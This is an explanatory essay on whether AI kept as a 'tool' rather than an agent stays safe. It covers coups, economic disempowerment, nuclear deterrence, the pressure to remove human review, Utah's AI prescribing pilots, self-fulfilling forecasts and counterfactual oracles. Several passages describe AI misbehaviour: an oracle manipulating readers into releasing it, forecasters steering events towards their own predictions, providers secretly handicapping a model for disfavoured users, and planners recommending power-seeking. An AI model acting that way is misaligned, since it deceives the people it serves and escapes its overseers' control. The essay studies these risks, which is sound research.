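A small group could gain power by using AI only as a tool if no one else had access to AI nearly as good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A president with such a tool could ask it how to word an emergency decree so that the courts would probably uphold it, while the opposition had to rely on ordinary lawyers. If the opposition and the courts had an equally good tool, they could use it to find the flaws in the decree.

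The public may not know that such a gap exists. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses that affected the internet's security, and almost nobody outside the companies knew about them until the companies issued warnings.

The main objection is that coups rarely fail for lack of clever ideas. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan usually requires many people to change what they do, and that those people disagree with one another and know things the planner doesn't. Fearon is writing about weapons programmes and public policy, but the point applies at least as strongly to a coup, which can fail because one commander changes their mind.

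However, good advice can lower that barrier by making an order look lawful. An official who would refuse to cancel an election might agree to postpone it after reading a persuasive legal opinion. This is probably the most realistic way for a tool to help a would-be dictator, because it lets people believe they are obeying the law.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about a slow change that nobody plans. As AI takes over more work, governments may come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages. Politicians may ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Public services might improve at each stage, and elections would continue. But citizens would have less to bargain with if the government no longer needed most of them.

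Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue, and a general strike stops half of all paid work. While the strike lasts, the government loses 30% of its revenue. If taxes on wages provided only 20%, it would lose 10%. Strikers could still cut off food or electricity, but the government would have much less financial reason to settle.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, bases a similar worry on the history of the welfare state. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up wealth and power partly because they feared revolution and strikes, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. Carvalho fears that elites who could rely on AI and robots would have little reason to keep supporting public schools or to agree to a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely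 bad outcome.

Both arguments are weaker if the AI is only a tool. Carvalho's elites can abandon everyone else because robots grow their food and run their factories, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to automate much of policing and war. A government with only a tool would still need nurses, lorry drivers and soldiers, and a strike by any of them would hurt about as much as it does now. Striking economists or government lawyers would have much less leverage. So the tool might at first shift bargaining power from office workers to manual workers and the security forces, which would not necessarily be good for democracy.

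*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI companies need investors, power stations and imported chips, which a society in serious political trouble might not supply. But an interruption might come too late for people to regain the influence they had lost.

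### When a company can withhold the tool

The owner of an indispensable tool gains power over its customers. Suppose a bank employs 100 analysts for £10 million a year, and an AI company offers to do their work for £2 million. Once the analysts have gone, the company can raise its price to almost £10 million before the bank has any reason to hire them back. If rebuilding the department took a year, the company could charge even more during that time. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If a second company sold an equally good tool for £2.5 million, the first couldn't charge much more than that.

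Carvalho describes how such market power might grow into political power. A government that wants economic growth and fears foreign competition gives its leading AI companies money, protection and exemptions from ordinary rules. The companies use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that use AI, until a few companies with close ties to the state own much of the economy. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole". The companies could then punish a critic by denying access to their models.

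Those who control the AI could secretly handicap it for people out of favour instead of openly refusing them service. Carvalho notes that the people affected might find this hard to prove. It would be especially hard with advice, because a slightly worse legal argument looks much like an honest attempt.

A company whose AI only gives advice has no force to stop a government from sending police to its data centre or cutting off its electricity. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes an ending in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. That is hard to imagine if the firms have only a tool. An alliance between the company and the government, which Carvalho expects, seems more plausible and would leave citizens with fewer places to appeal.

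Competition could prevent much of this. Carvalho was writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable and cheap model that anyone could download. He accepted that the threat of denying access would lose most of its force if small organisations could run such models. (Wider access would also give more people dangerous help.) But he thought power could still concentrate if the best AI needed enormous computing power to run, or if governments restricted it for security reasons. Competition between the models on sale also doesn't protect customers against a better model that a company keeps for itself or its government.

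The same dependence can exist between countries. Carvalho expects most countries to rely on AI from the United States or China, either of which could damage a foreign economy by cutting off its supply of artificial labour. Other governments might also struggle to tax AI companies, which can shift profits to tax havens. The Centre for Future Generations considers the European Union particularly exposed.

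### Deterrence and hidden submarines

Nuclear weapons give a country some protection against a richer or technically superior rival. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack because the attack would probably fail or do the attacker too much harm. Between nuclear powers, it depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, as a guest explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. This is why North Korea, with about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion.

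Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and each has a 90% chance of staying hidden from an attacker. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a one in ten billion chance (0.1<sup>10</sup>) of finding all ten. At least one will almost certainly survive, and a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads.

Now suppose better analysis of sensor data cuts each submarine's chance of staying hidden to 10%. The chance that at least one survives is then 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. An attacker would still probably suffer nuclear retaliation, which should deter almost any leader. But the country that owns the submarines would face a 35% chance of losing all of them. That could frighten it into building more weapons or preparing to fire at the first warning, even if the ability to find submarines is too unreliable for a rival to use.

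RAND reached a similar conclusion from workshops it held in 2017. According to Government Executive (2018), RAND warned in its report that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

Both calculations assume that finding one submarine doesn't help to find the others. That assumption might be false for a new method, for example one that detects a disturbance that every submarine of the same design leaves in the water.

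| Chance that each submarine stays hidden | Chance that at least one of ten survives, if the attacker must find each separately | The same chance, if one method finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.999% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |

In the first row, each submarine is equally safe in both cases. But if there is a 10% chance that the rival has found a method that works on all of them, the risk of losing the whole fleet rises from one in ten billion to one in ten. Building more submarines of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

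### Could better analysis really find them?

A tool AI might discover new ways to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine and could also locate missile launchers on lorries. Certain lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Tracking submarines after detecting them would require underwater drones, which need more autonomy than a tool has.

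In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is only a thought experiment, and they say nobody can yet make a sound projection of AI's effect on science. But it shows how a submarine designed to serve for decades could become easy to find early in its life.

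Besides finding submarines, an attacker would have to destroy missile silos and mobile launchers, prevent the other side from firing on warning, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale argues that expense, more than physical limits, has prevented this, and expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's own figures seem to weaken the case. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by roughly a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require huge savings on factory work and materials. Pimpale expects some of these savings, because design and testing make up much of the price of components. Pimpale also thinks defence contractors could save more than commercial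 firms.

Even a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors might not be enough to give missile defence the advantage. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut would only make the two costs equal. The example gives missile defence a clear advantage by supposing that an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

Fearon doubts that any AI could give a leader enough confidence to attack. Thousands of things would have to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37%.

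The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, keeping command systems off outside networks, and choosing some movements at random, since even the most intelligent system can't predict a random choice it can't observe. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy navy. A state facing near-perfect missile defence could instead smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory.

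These countermeasures make a successful first strike very unlikely, but some would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden near an enemy city could fall into the wrong hands, and a government that fears losing its missiles may leave itself only minutes to decide whether a warning is false. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring new risks as well as costs.

He also expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against countries without nuclear weapons, and compares its possible effect with that of the drones that helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks better targeting will generally favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, but the first country to use it well could still seize territory before others caught up.

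### How slowly armies change

People still have to turn a tool's designs into weapons and learn to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared an army that can't to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Large projects such as satellite networks also take years and are hard to hide, which gives rivals time to respond.

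This delay offers less protection when the advance is in software. A navy that already has years of recordings from underwater microphones could run a new method of analysis on them without building anything, and its rivals might never know. The defender might need a new class of submarine, which would take far longer. Until then, cheap measures such as decoys and random patrols would have to protect its fleet.

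### The temptation to strike first

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough can provoke an attack even if the breakthrough never comes. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents for such thinking, though neither led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

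A country that is falling behind has a stronger incentive to start a conflict if it expects its rival to pull ahead suddenly. Pruet and colleagues point out that the weaker side gains little from starting one if AI's benefits arrive gradually. Waiting looks much riskier if it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage almost at once.

Suppose a leader thinks domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the retaliation that sabotage would provoke. If sabotage were certain to work, it would look worthwhile once the chance of domination exceeded 10%. If sabotage had an even chance of working, the threshold would be 20%. Better information about the rival's real capabilities could therefore prevent an attack if it showed that the danger was small.

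*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could deter countries from trying to use AI to dominate the rest, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried, its rivals would disable its AI project. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

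*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably only delay AI development. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. Nuclear deterrence also has a fairly clear line, since everyone can tell when a nuclear bomb has gone off, but it is much harder to tell when a rival's AI research has become threatening enough to justify an attack.

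A promise to build only tools would do little to calm such fears. A rival can't tell from satellite photographs of a data centre whether the model inside gives advice or acts on its own, and might be just as frightened of a tool that designed better interceptors.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that a quicker and more open race to AGI might be safer, because she thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous part. Miles Brundage replies that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever its rivals develop, regardless of who wins. That would include making nuclear forces harder to find before anyone has a method for finding them, because a country that waits for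 proof of such a method may not have time to build replacements.

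## Would a tool AI stay a tool?

A country that fears its rivals' AI has a reason to let its own AI act without waiting for people. A company losing customers to a faster competitor has a similar but weaker reason. AI would therefore remain a tool only if people kept choosing tools when they could have agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that they wouldn't, because agents get more done and because a system free to act also becomes better at answering questions.

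### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If engineers can speed up only part of a process, the rest of it limits the total gain. Let *h* be the share of the time that human review takes, and suppose an AI does everything else *k* times as fast as before. The whole process then runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*h*, so if review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

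An insurer's staff might spend 10 minutes preparing a decision on each claim and another 10 minutes reviewing it. The table compares this insurer with a rival that has stopped reviewing its decisions.

| Speed of preparation | Time with review | Time without review | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
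| 100 times as fast | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

The review takes 10 minutes throughout, but the better the AI gets, the further it puts the insurer behind.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each order would always be beaten by faster firms. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Gwern didn't find this very surprising, since a firm with enough people checking its trades to catch such faults would be too slow to make money.

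Most work isn't a race, though. A claimant will hardly care whether a decision takes six seconds or ten minutes, and the insurer can handle more claims by hiring more reviewers. The main drawback of review is then its cost. At £30 an hour, ten minutes of review costs £5 a claim. If it prevents one £10,000 mistake in every 1,000 claims, it saves £10 a claim and is worth keeping. If a better AI makes that mistake only once in 10,000 claims, the review saves £1 a claim, and an insurer that looks only at costs will drop it.

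So the pressure exists even where nobody is in a hurry, but it is weak where mistakes are very expensive. The pressure also depends on who pays for those mistakes. If customers bore two-thirds of the losses, the review would save the insurer only £3.33 a claim even with the weaker AI, and the insurer would drop the review too early.

People may also drop a review because it no longer helps. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, and that later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human player made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

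### Does acting make a system better at answering?

An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to answer without acting. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool at any task, provided it has learned when not to act. Gwern expects the agent to be better, because much of the skill in solving a problem lies in choosing what to compute, look up or test.

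Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need roughly 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree or so. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, and ten tests are enough. Similarly, a model that chooses which examples to learn from can need fewer of them. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game had reached.

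But most of these choices don't make a system an agent in the sense that matters here. A strict tool can decide which part of a question deserves more computation, and a program that plays against itself changes nothing outside the computer. A system that chooses what to look up is a loose tool. Only tests in the outside world would need an AI agent, and even those could be run by a person. In the laboratory example, a tool could specify each temperature and a technician could heat the sample.

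The technical argument is therefore strong against strict tools and much weaker against loose ones. It is somewhat stronger against loose tools when a problem needs thousands of tests, each depending on the last, because the technician's time then becomes the slow step and Amdahl's law applies again.

### From answers to actions

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little work. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) quotes a short program sketch that Karnofsky wrote to explain his idea. The last line of the sketch reports the best action to the user. A programmer who changed "report" to "execute" would have an agent.

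Today's language models have no such line to change, since they only produce text. But a short ordinary program can make one act.

1. A person types a goal, such as booking a hotel room in Leeds for under £90. The program sends it to the model with a list of commands that the program can carry out, such as "search" and "book".
2. The model replies with text, perhaps a search for rooms in Leeds.
3. The program recognises the command and runs it.
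4. The program adds the results to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies that the job is done.

At every turn the model has only answered a question. If the program pauses for the user to click before each booking, a person is still deciding. Without the pause, the system is an agent, even though the model is the same.

People tried to turn language models into agents almost at once. A commenter on the 2023 online essay *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that within weeks, in June 2020, someone had connected OpenAI's language model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Early attempts mostly went badly, partly because errors accumulate over a long job. If each step has a 97% chance of being right, a 100-step job has no errors only about 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it has none about 90% of the time. Real agents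 can also notice and correct some of their mistakes. Models had to become more reliable before they could work for days, but nobody had to invent a new kind of system.

Karnofsky argued that most software naturally makes suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that it seems this way because people notice only the programs they interact with. A computer rearranges its memory without anyone's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix the same way. In his view, consulting a person usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. His examples are good evidence about narrow programs, which engineers can test thoroughly before release, but weaker evidence about a general AI, which will face situations that nobody has tested.

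### Advice that works on the reader

Yudkowsky also doubted that reporting is as different from acting as it sounds. If a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow in full, the system has to choose what to tell the user about it. If its makers score it on how accurately the user understands the plan, it has to predict how different explanations would change the user's beliefs and choose between them on that basis. He called the instruction to only make suggestions "just more English", because nobody had turned it into a precise specification.

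Recommendation systems have already become somewhat more like agents. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that also considered the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", and called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The system still looks like a tool because viewers choose what to watch. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool, has changed in a similar way, since Google presumably tests different versions and keeps those that people use most.

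As a partial remedy, the engineer Drexler (2019) suggests in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers score advice by how well things would turn out if the client followed it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the client has a 50% chance of accepting an honest description and a 90% chance of accepting an exaggerated one. An adviser trained on actual results would average 5 points for honesty and 9 for exaggeration. An adviser trained on results given acceptance would score 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. But Drexler warns that developers who compete for users may still end up with the most appealing advice instead of the best.

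### What people have built

By 2023 there was some evidence for both Karnofsky's forecast and Gwern's. Chatbots were mostly tools, but companies were trying to turn them into agents. In the discussion of *AGI isn’t just a technology*, a sceptic pointed out that language models had become very capable while showing surprisingly little agency, which theorists of AI risk hadn't predicted. The commenter who recalled the 2020 experiment thought the models had plenty of agency, and listed the plugins and web browsers that companies had already connected to them.

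The two commenters were partly talking about different things. The sceptic was looking for a model with some drive of its own, and saw none. The other commenter counted a model as an agent if it would use whatever it was given access to. Gwern's economic argument depends only on the second kind of agency, because users can supply the goals.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured what developers have connected to models since then. Stein searched public code repositories for functions that a model can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software, and found 177,436 published between November 2024 and February 2026. (Developers call these functions "tools", but the term is unrelated to tool AI.) A language model sorted the functions into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something outside the model,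 for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people labelled 100 functions each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Functions that take actions rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, though they made up only 36% of published functions. Their share of downloads among functions from registered companies rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose functions that let a model operate a web browser or a whole computer.

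This is good evidence that developers want models to act, but it doesn't show that most AI use has become agentic. People who only chat with a model don't need these functions, so they don't appear in the data. Download figures were available for only about a quarter of the functions, and a download doesn't mean that anyone used the function. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work.

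The figures also don't measure how often a person still approves each action, since a program can use the same email function whether or not it waits for approval. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent with that limit is more autonomous than a pure tool but less autonomous than the agents in Gwern's argument.

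Most of the action functions supported work with moderate stakes, such as running computer systems. Finance was an exception. The number of servers offering payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, Stein found functions for processing images but none for authorising prescriptions.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is now testing that step. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there that an AI writes without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians withdraw in stages.

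| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Reviews each week's prescriptions after they have gone out |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10% once a month |

The system is a tool for the first 100 patients. It becomes an agent with the 101st because, although a physician still looks at every case, the patient may already be using the cream before the physician does so.

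Cost matters much more here than speed, since acne can wait a day. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. If a physician earning $200 an hour spent three minutes on each prescription, each review would cost $10, or two months' subscription. A company can't keep selling the service for $5 a month for long if a doctor has to approve everything.

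The early stages can catch common problems but may miss rare ones. If the software made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case among the first 500 would be only 39%. Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests should have revealed such a mistake if the cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

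The state doesn't have to let review shrink on schedule. In another of its pilots, Legion Health's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians check the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. They check the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, before moving to monthly random samples. A third company, Doctronic, had been renewing prescriptions for about three months when the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every one. The state later made Doctronic's test stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs instead of 250 in total.

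Still, these pilots treat human approval as a stage to pass through. A company that does well earns the right to less of it.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler makes the best-developed case that general AI needn't be a general agent. He observes that people value AI for particular services, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or driving a car. Many systems with limited tasks could together provide all such services, including developing new ones. People would then have general ability on demand without giving a broad goal to any single machine.

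An engineering firm, for example, could use one system to discuss a design with the client and another to turn the client's wishes into a technical specification. Other systems would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results. The client would choose among the best. Drexler argues that competitors wouldn't want to cut out the client's involvement to save time, because the work is meant to give people what they want.

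He accepts that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, where there is more time and more at stake. An AI good enough to make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one quickly. Leaders can also approve instant responses in advance, as they do in American nuclear strategy.

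Amdahl's law supports Drexler here. If a merger takes a year to carry out and the board spends a week deciding on it, removing the board would save only about 2% of the time. A trading firm gains far more by removing people from each order, so Gwern and Drexler can both be right about different decisions.

But Drexler's services are not all tools. A self-driving car provides a bounded service, yet it steers without anyone approving each move. Drexler argues mainly against building one all-purpose agent, which leaves room for many limited ones, and their decisions can add up. If AI sets a shop's prices, orders its stock and plans its staff's shifts, the owner may still approve the yearly strategy but have little else to decide.

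AI has also developed differently from Drexler's picture of many specialised systems. A single leading model can now translate, write software and draft contracts. Companies often use instructions and permissions to limit such a model to a narrow job, which keeps part of Drexler's idea, but they can widen the job by changing a setting. Claude Fable 5.2 divides large projects among hundreds of subagents, much as Drexler imagined dividing work among services, except that an AI assigns the tasks.

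Drexler claims that people would have little practical reason to build dangerous general agents. But he sees "no bright line" between safe services and such agents, and he thinks people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it.

### Liability, regulation and trust

Gwern accepted that legal rules and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, or even stop it in some cases. Airliners still carry pilots, for example, although Gwern doubted that they make flights safer on balance. Even so, Gwern expected the pressure to move to agents would remain.

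Liability changes the insurer's calculation above. A company that has to pay for all its mistakes has more reason to keep reviewing. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. The companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and they can't broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm in their terms of use.

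It is less clear how a court would divide the blame. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible in the way a signing doctor is, mostly because no one has brought them the question. This uncertainty probably leads cautious companies to keep human reviewers. Insurance could have the opposite effect, because a company that can insure against an AI's mistakes can compare the premium with the cost of its reviewers. Doctronic says it already has such a policy.

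Regulation is a firmer barrier where the law reserves a task for licensed people. Utah had to set aside its own rule before Nolla could start. Nolla's permission lasts one year, and the state can renew it for up to two more. Utah has kept controlled drugs and emergency care out of its prescribing pilots. According to guidance from the Utah Office of AI Policy, the state is less willing to test an AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

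Professional distrust also slows the move towards AI acting alone. HealthDay reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and that he didn't think it could meet the standards required of doctors. Utah's medical licensing board had earlier protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic. The state kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list, and Nolla met the board before winning approval.

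These barriers are much lower in software development, where programmers need no licence and can usually undo a bad change. That may be one reason software development dominates Stein's data. A country could require a doctor's approval for every prescription and still have agents writing and updating its hospitals' software.

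## Can people keep control of a system that only answers?

A doctor who approves every prescription an AI writes controls the outcome only if they can tell a good prescription from a bad one. For some questions, even being able to judge the answer isn't enough, because giving the answer changes the facts it describes. So control can fail because of the system's answers or the people who read them.

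### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Suppose a newspaper asks a widely trusted AI how likely a certain bank is to fail this month, and prints the answer. If the AI answers 5%, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing for reasons other than a run. If the AI answers 99%, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank almost certainly fails. Either forecast would be accurate, because depositors act on it.

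| Published chance of failure | Actual chance once people have read it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. It is performatively stable if it matches what happens after people act on it. In the table, 5% and 99% are both stable. (There is a third stable forecast somewhere between 40% and 60%, but a small error in either direction leads away from it.)

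Developers usually correct a drifting forecast by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast with close to the smallest possible error. But that error measures only accuracy, not harm to depositors. In a hypothetical series of identical banks, the model's first forecast could decide whether there is a banking crisis. If the model first forecasts a 40% chance of failure, a quarter of the banks fail, retraining lowers the forecast to 25%, 12% then fail, and the forecast ends up near 5%. If it starts at 60%, 80% fail and the forecast climbs towards 99%.

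Scoring the AI on accuracy can make this worse. A common penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the AI publishes 5%, its average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. If it publishes 99%, the same calculation gives 0.0099, because near-certain events are easier to predict. A system that picks the forecast it expects to score best will therefore announce the run, even if it has no goal of harming the bank.

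Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, distinguish learning from steering. A forecaster can reduce its errors by understanding the world better (learning) or by pushing the world towards its forecasts (steering). A record of accurate forecasts doesn't show which method the forecaster used. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

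This problem arises where the outcome depends on how people react, as with bank runs, share prices and shortages, and governments would want to ask a capable AI about those things. Weather forecasts don't have it, since rain falls whether or not anyone expects it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a flood warning predicts deaths and persuades a town to evacuate, it will look wrong afterwards, although it saved lives.

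### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" meant to remove the incentive to steer.

1. A person asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces an answer and shuts down.
3. Usually the person then reads the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever the answer was.
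4. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

Let *I* be 1 when the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. If *F* is the true result and *o* the oracle's answer, the reward could be

−*I* × (*F* − *o*)².

Only hidden answers affect the oracle's reward, so it does best by giving the average result it expects when nobody reads the answer. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when no forecast appears, the oracle's best answer is 5%. Announcing a run would not increase its reward, because depositors never see the answers that are rewarded.

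The design is meant to hold up even against an extremely capable oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing the oracle, and that the oracle would prefer release to everything else. But an answer can trick people only if they read it, and the oracle gets zero reward when they do.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ from what happens when people do. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but actual profits were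 still 30% higher than its published forecasts. An ordinary forecaster could have predicted this company's profit correctly by publishing 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but that would have raised the profit by 75%.

People want this error in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks is hoping for self-defeating prophecies, which lead people to prevent what they predict. The error is less useful to an investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit.

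Training is also slow. If the device hides one answer in 1,000, the oracle needs half a million questions to get 500 scored answers, and each hidden answer leaves somebody without help. The person who asked can't turn to a second oracle either. If the first could anticipate that, it might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A public chatbot could hardly follow this rule, because thousands of people may ask it the same thing on the same day. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids some of these problems, in which answers go missing only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

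A machine must also be able to score the result of each question without anyone having seen the answer. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors still test the treatment whenever the device hides the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but it does not protect the bank, because a single "yes" from a trusted oracle could start the run.

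### Harmful plans from a system that wants nothing

People would ask a tool AI for plans as well as forecasts, and a powerful planner can propose terrible plans even if it has no aims of its own.

Suppose a health minister asks for the plan that will shorten hospital waiting lists the most. The AI scores each plan by the number of names left on the list. One plan in 1,000 is a harmful shortcut, such as making referrals so difficult that sick people never join the list, and these shortcuts outscore every legitimate plan. A planner that examines ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding a shortcut. One that examines 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one that examines 10,000 will almost certainly find one and rank it first. The risk rises because the system searches more plans for a high score on a measure that leaves out most of what the minister cares about, even though its motives are the same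 in each case.

Some dangerous steps, such as gaining money and influence or preventing opponents from interfering, help with most goals, so they would turn up in plans for almost anything. Writers on AI risk usually worry that an agent would pursue these things for itself, but a planner with no goals could also recommend them to its user because they work. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the proposal discussed below, gives an example in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer is a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to cure it.

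A person still has to carry out the plan, and the minister would probably notice a proposal to block referrals. Six sensible-looking changes to forms and appointment rules that together obstructed referrals would be harder to notice. Adding conditions to the request helps only against the harms someone remembered to list. A more general remedy would be to have a second system, with no stake in the answer, estimate how likely each plan is to cause harm.

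### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to compute the probability that an answer is true.

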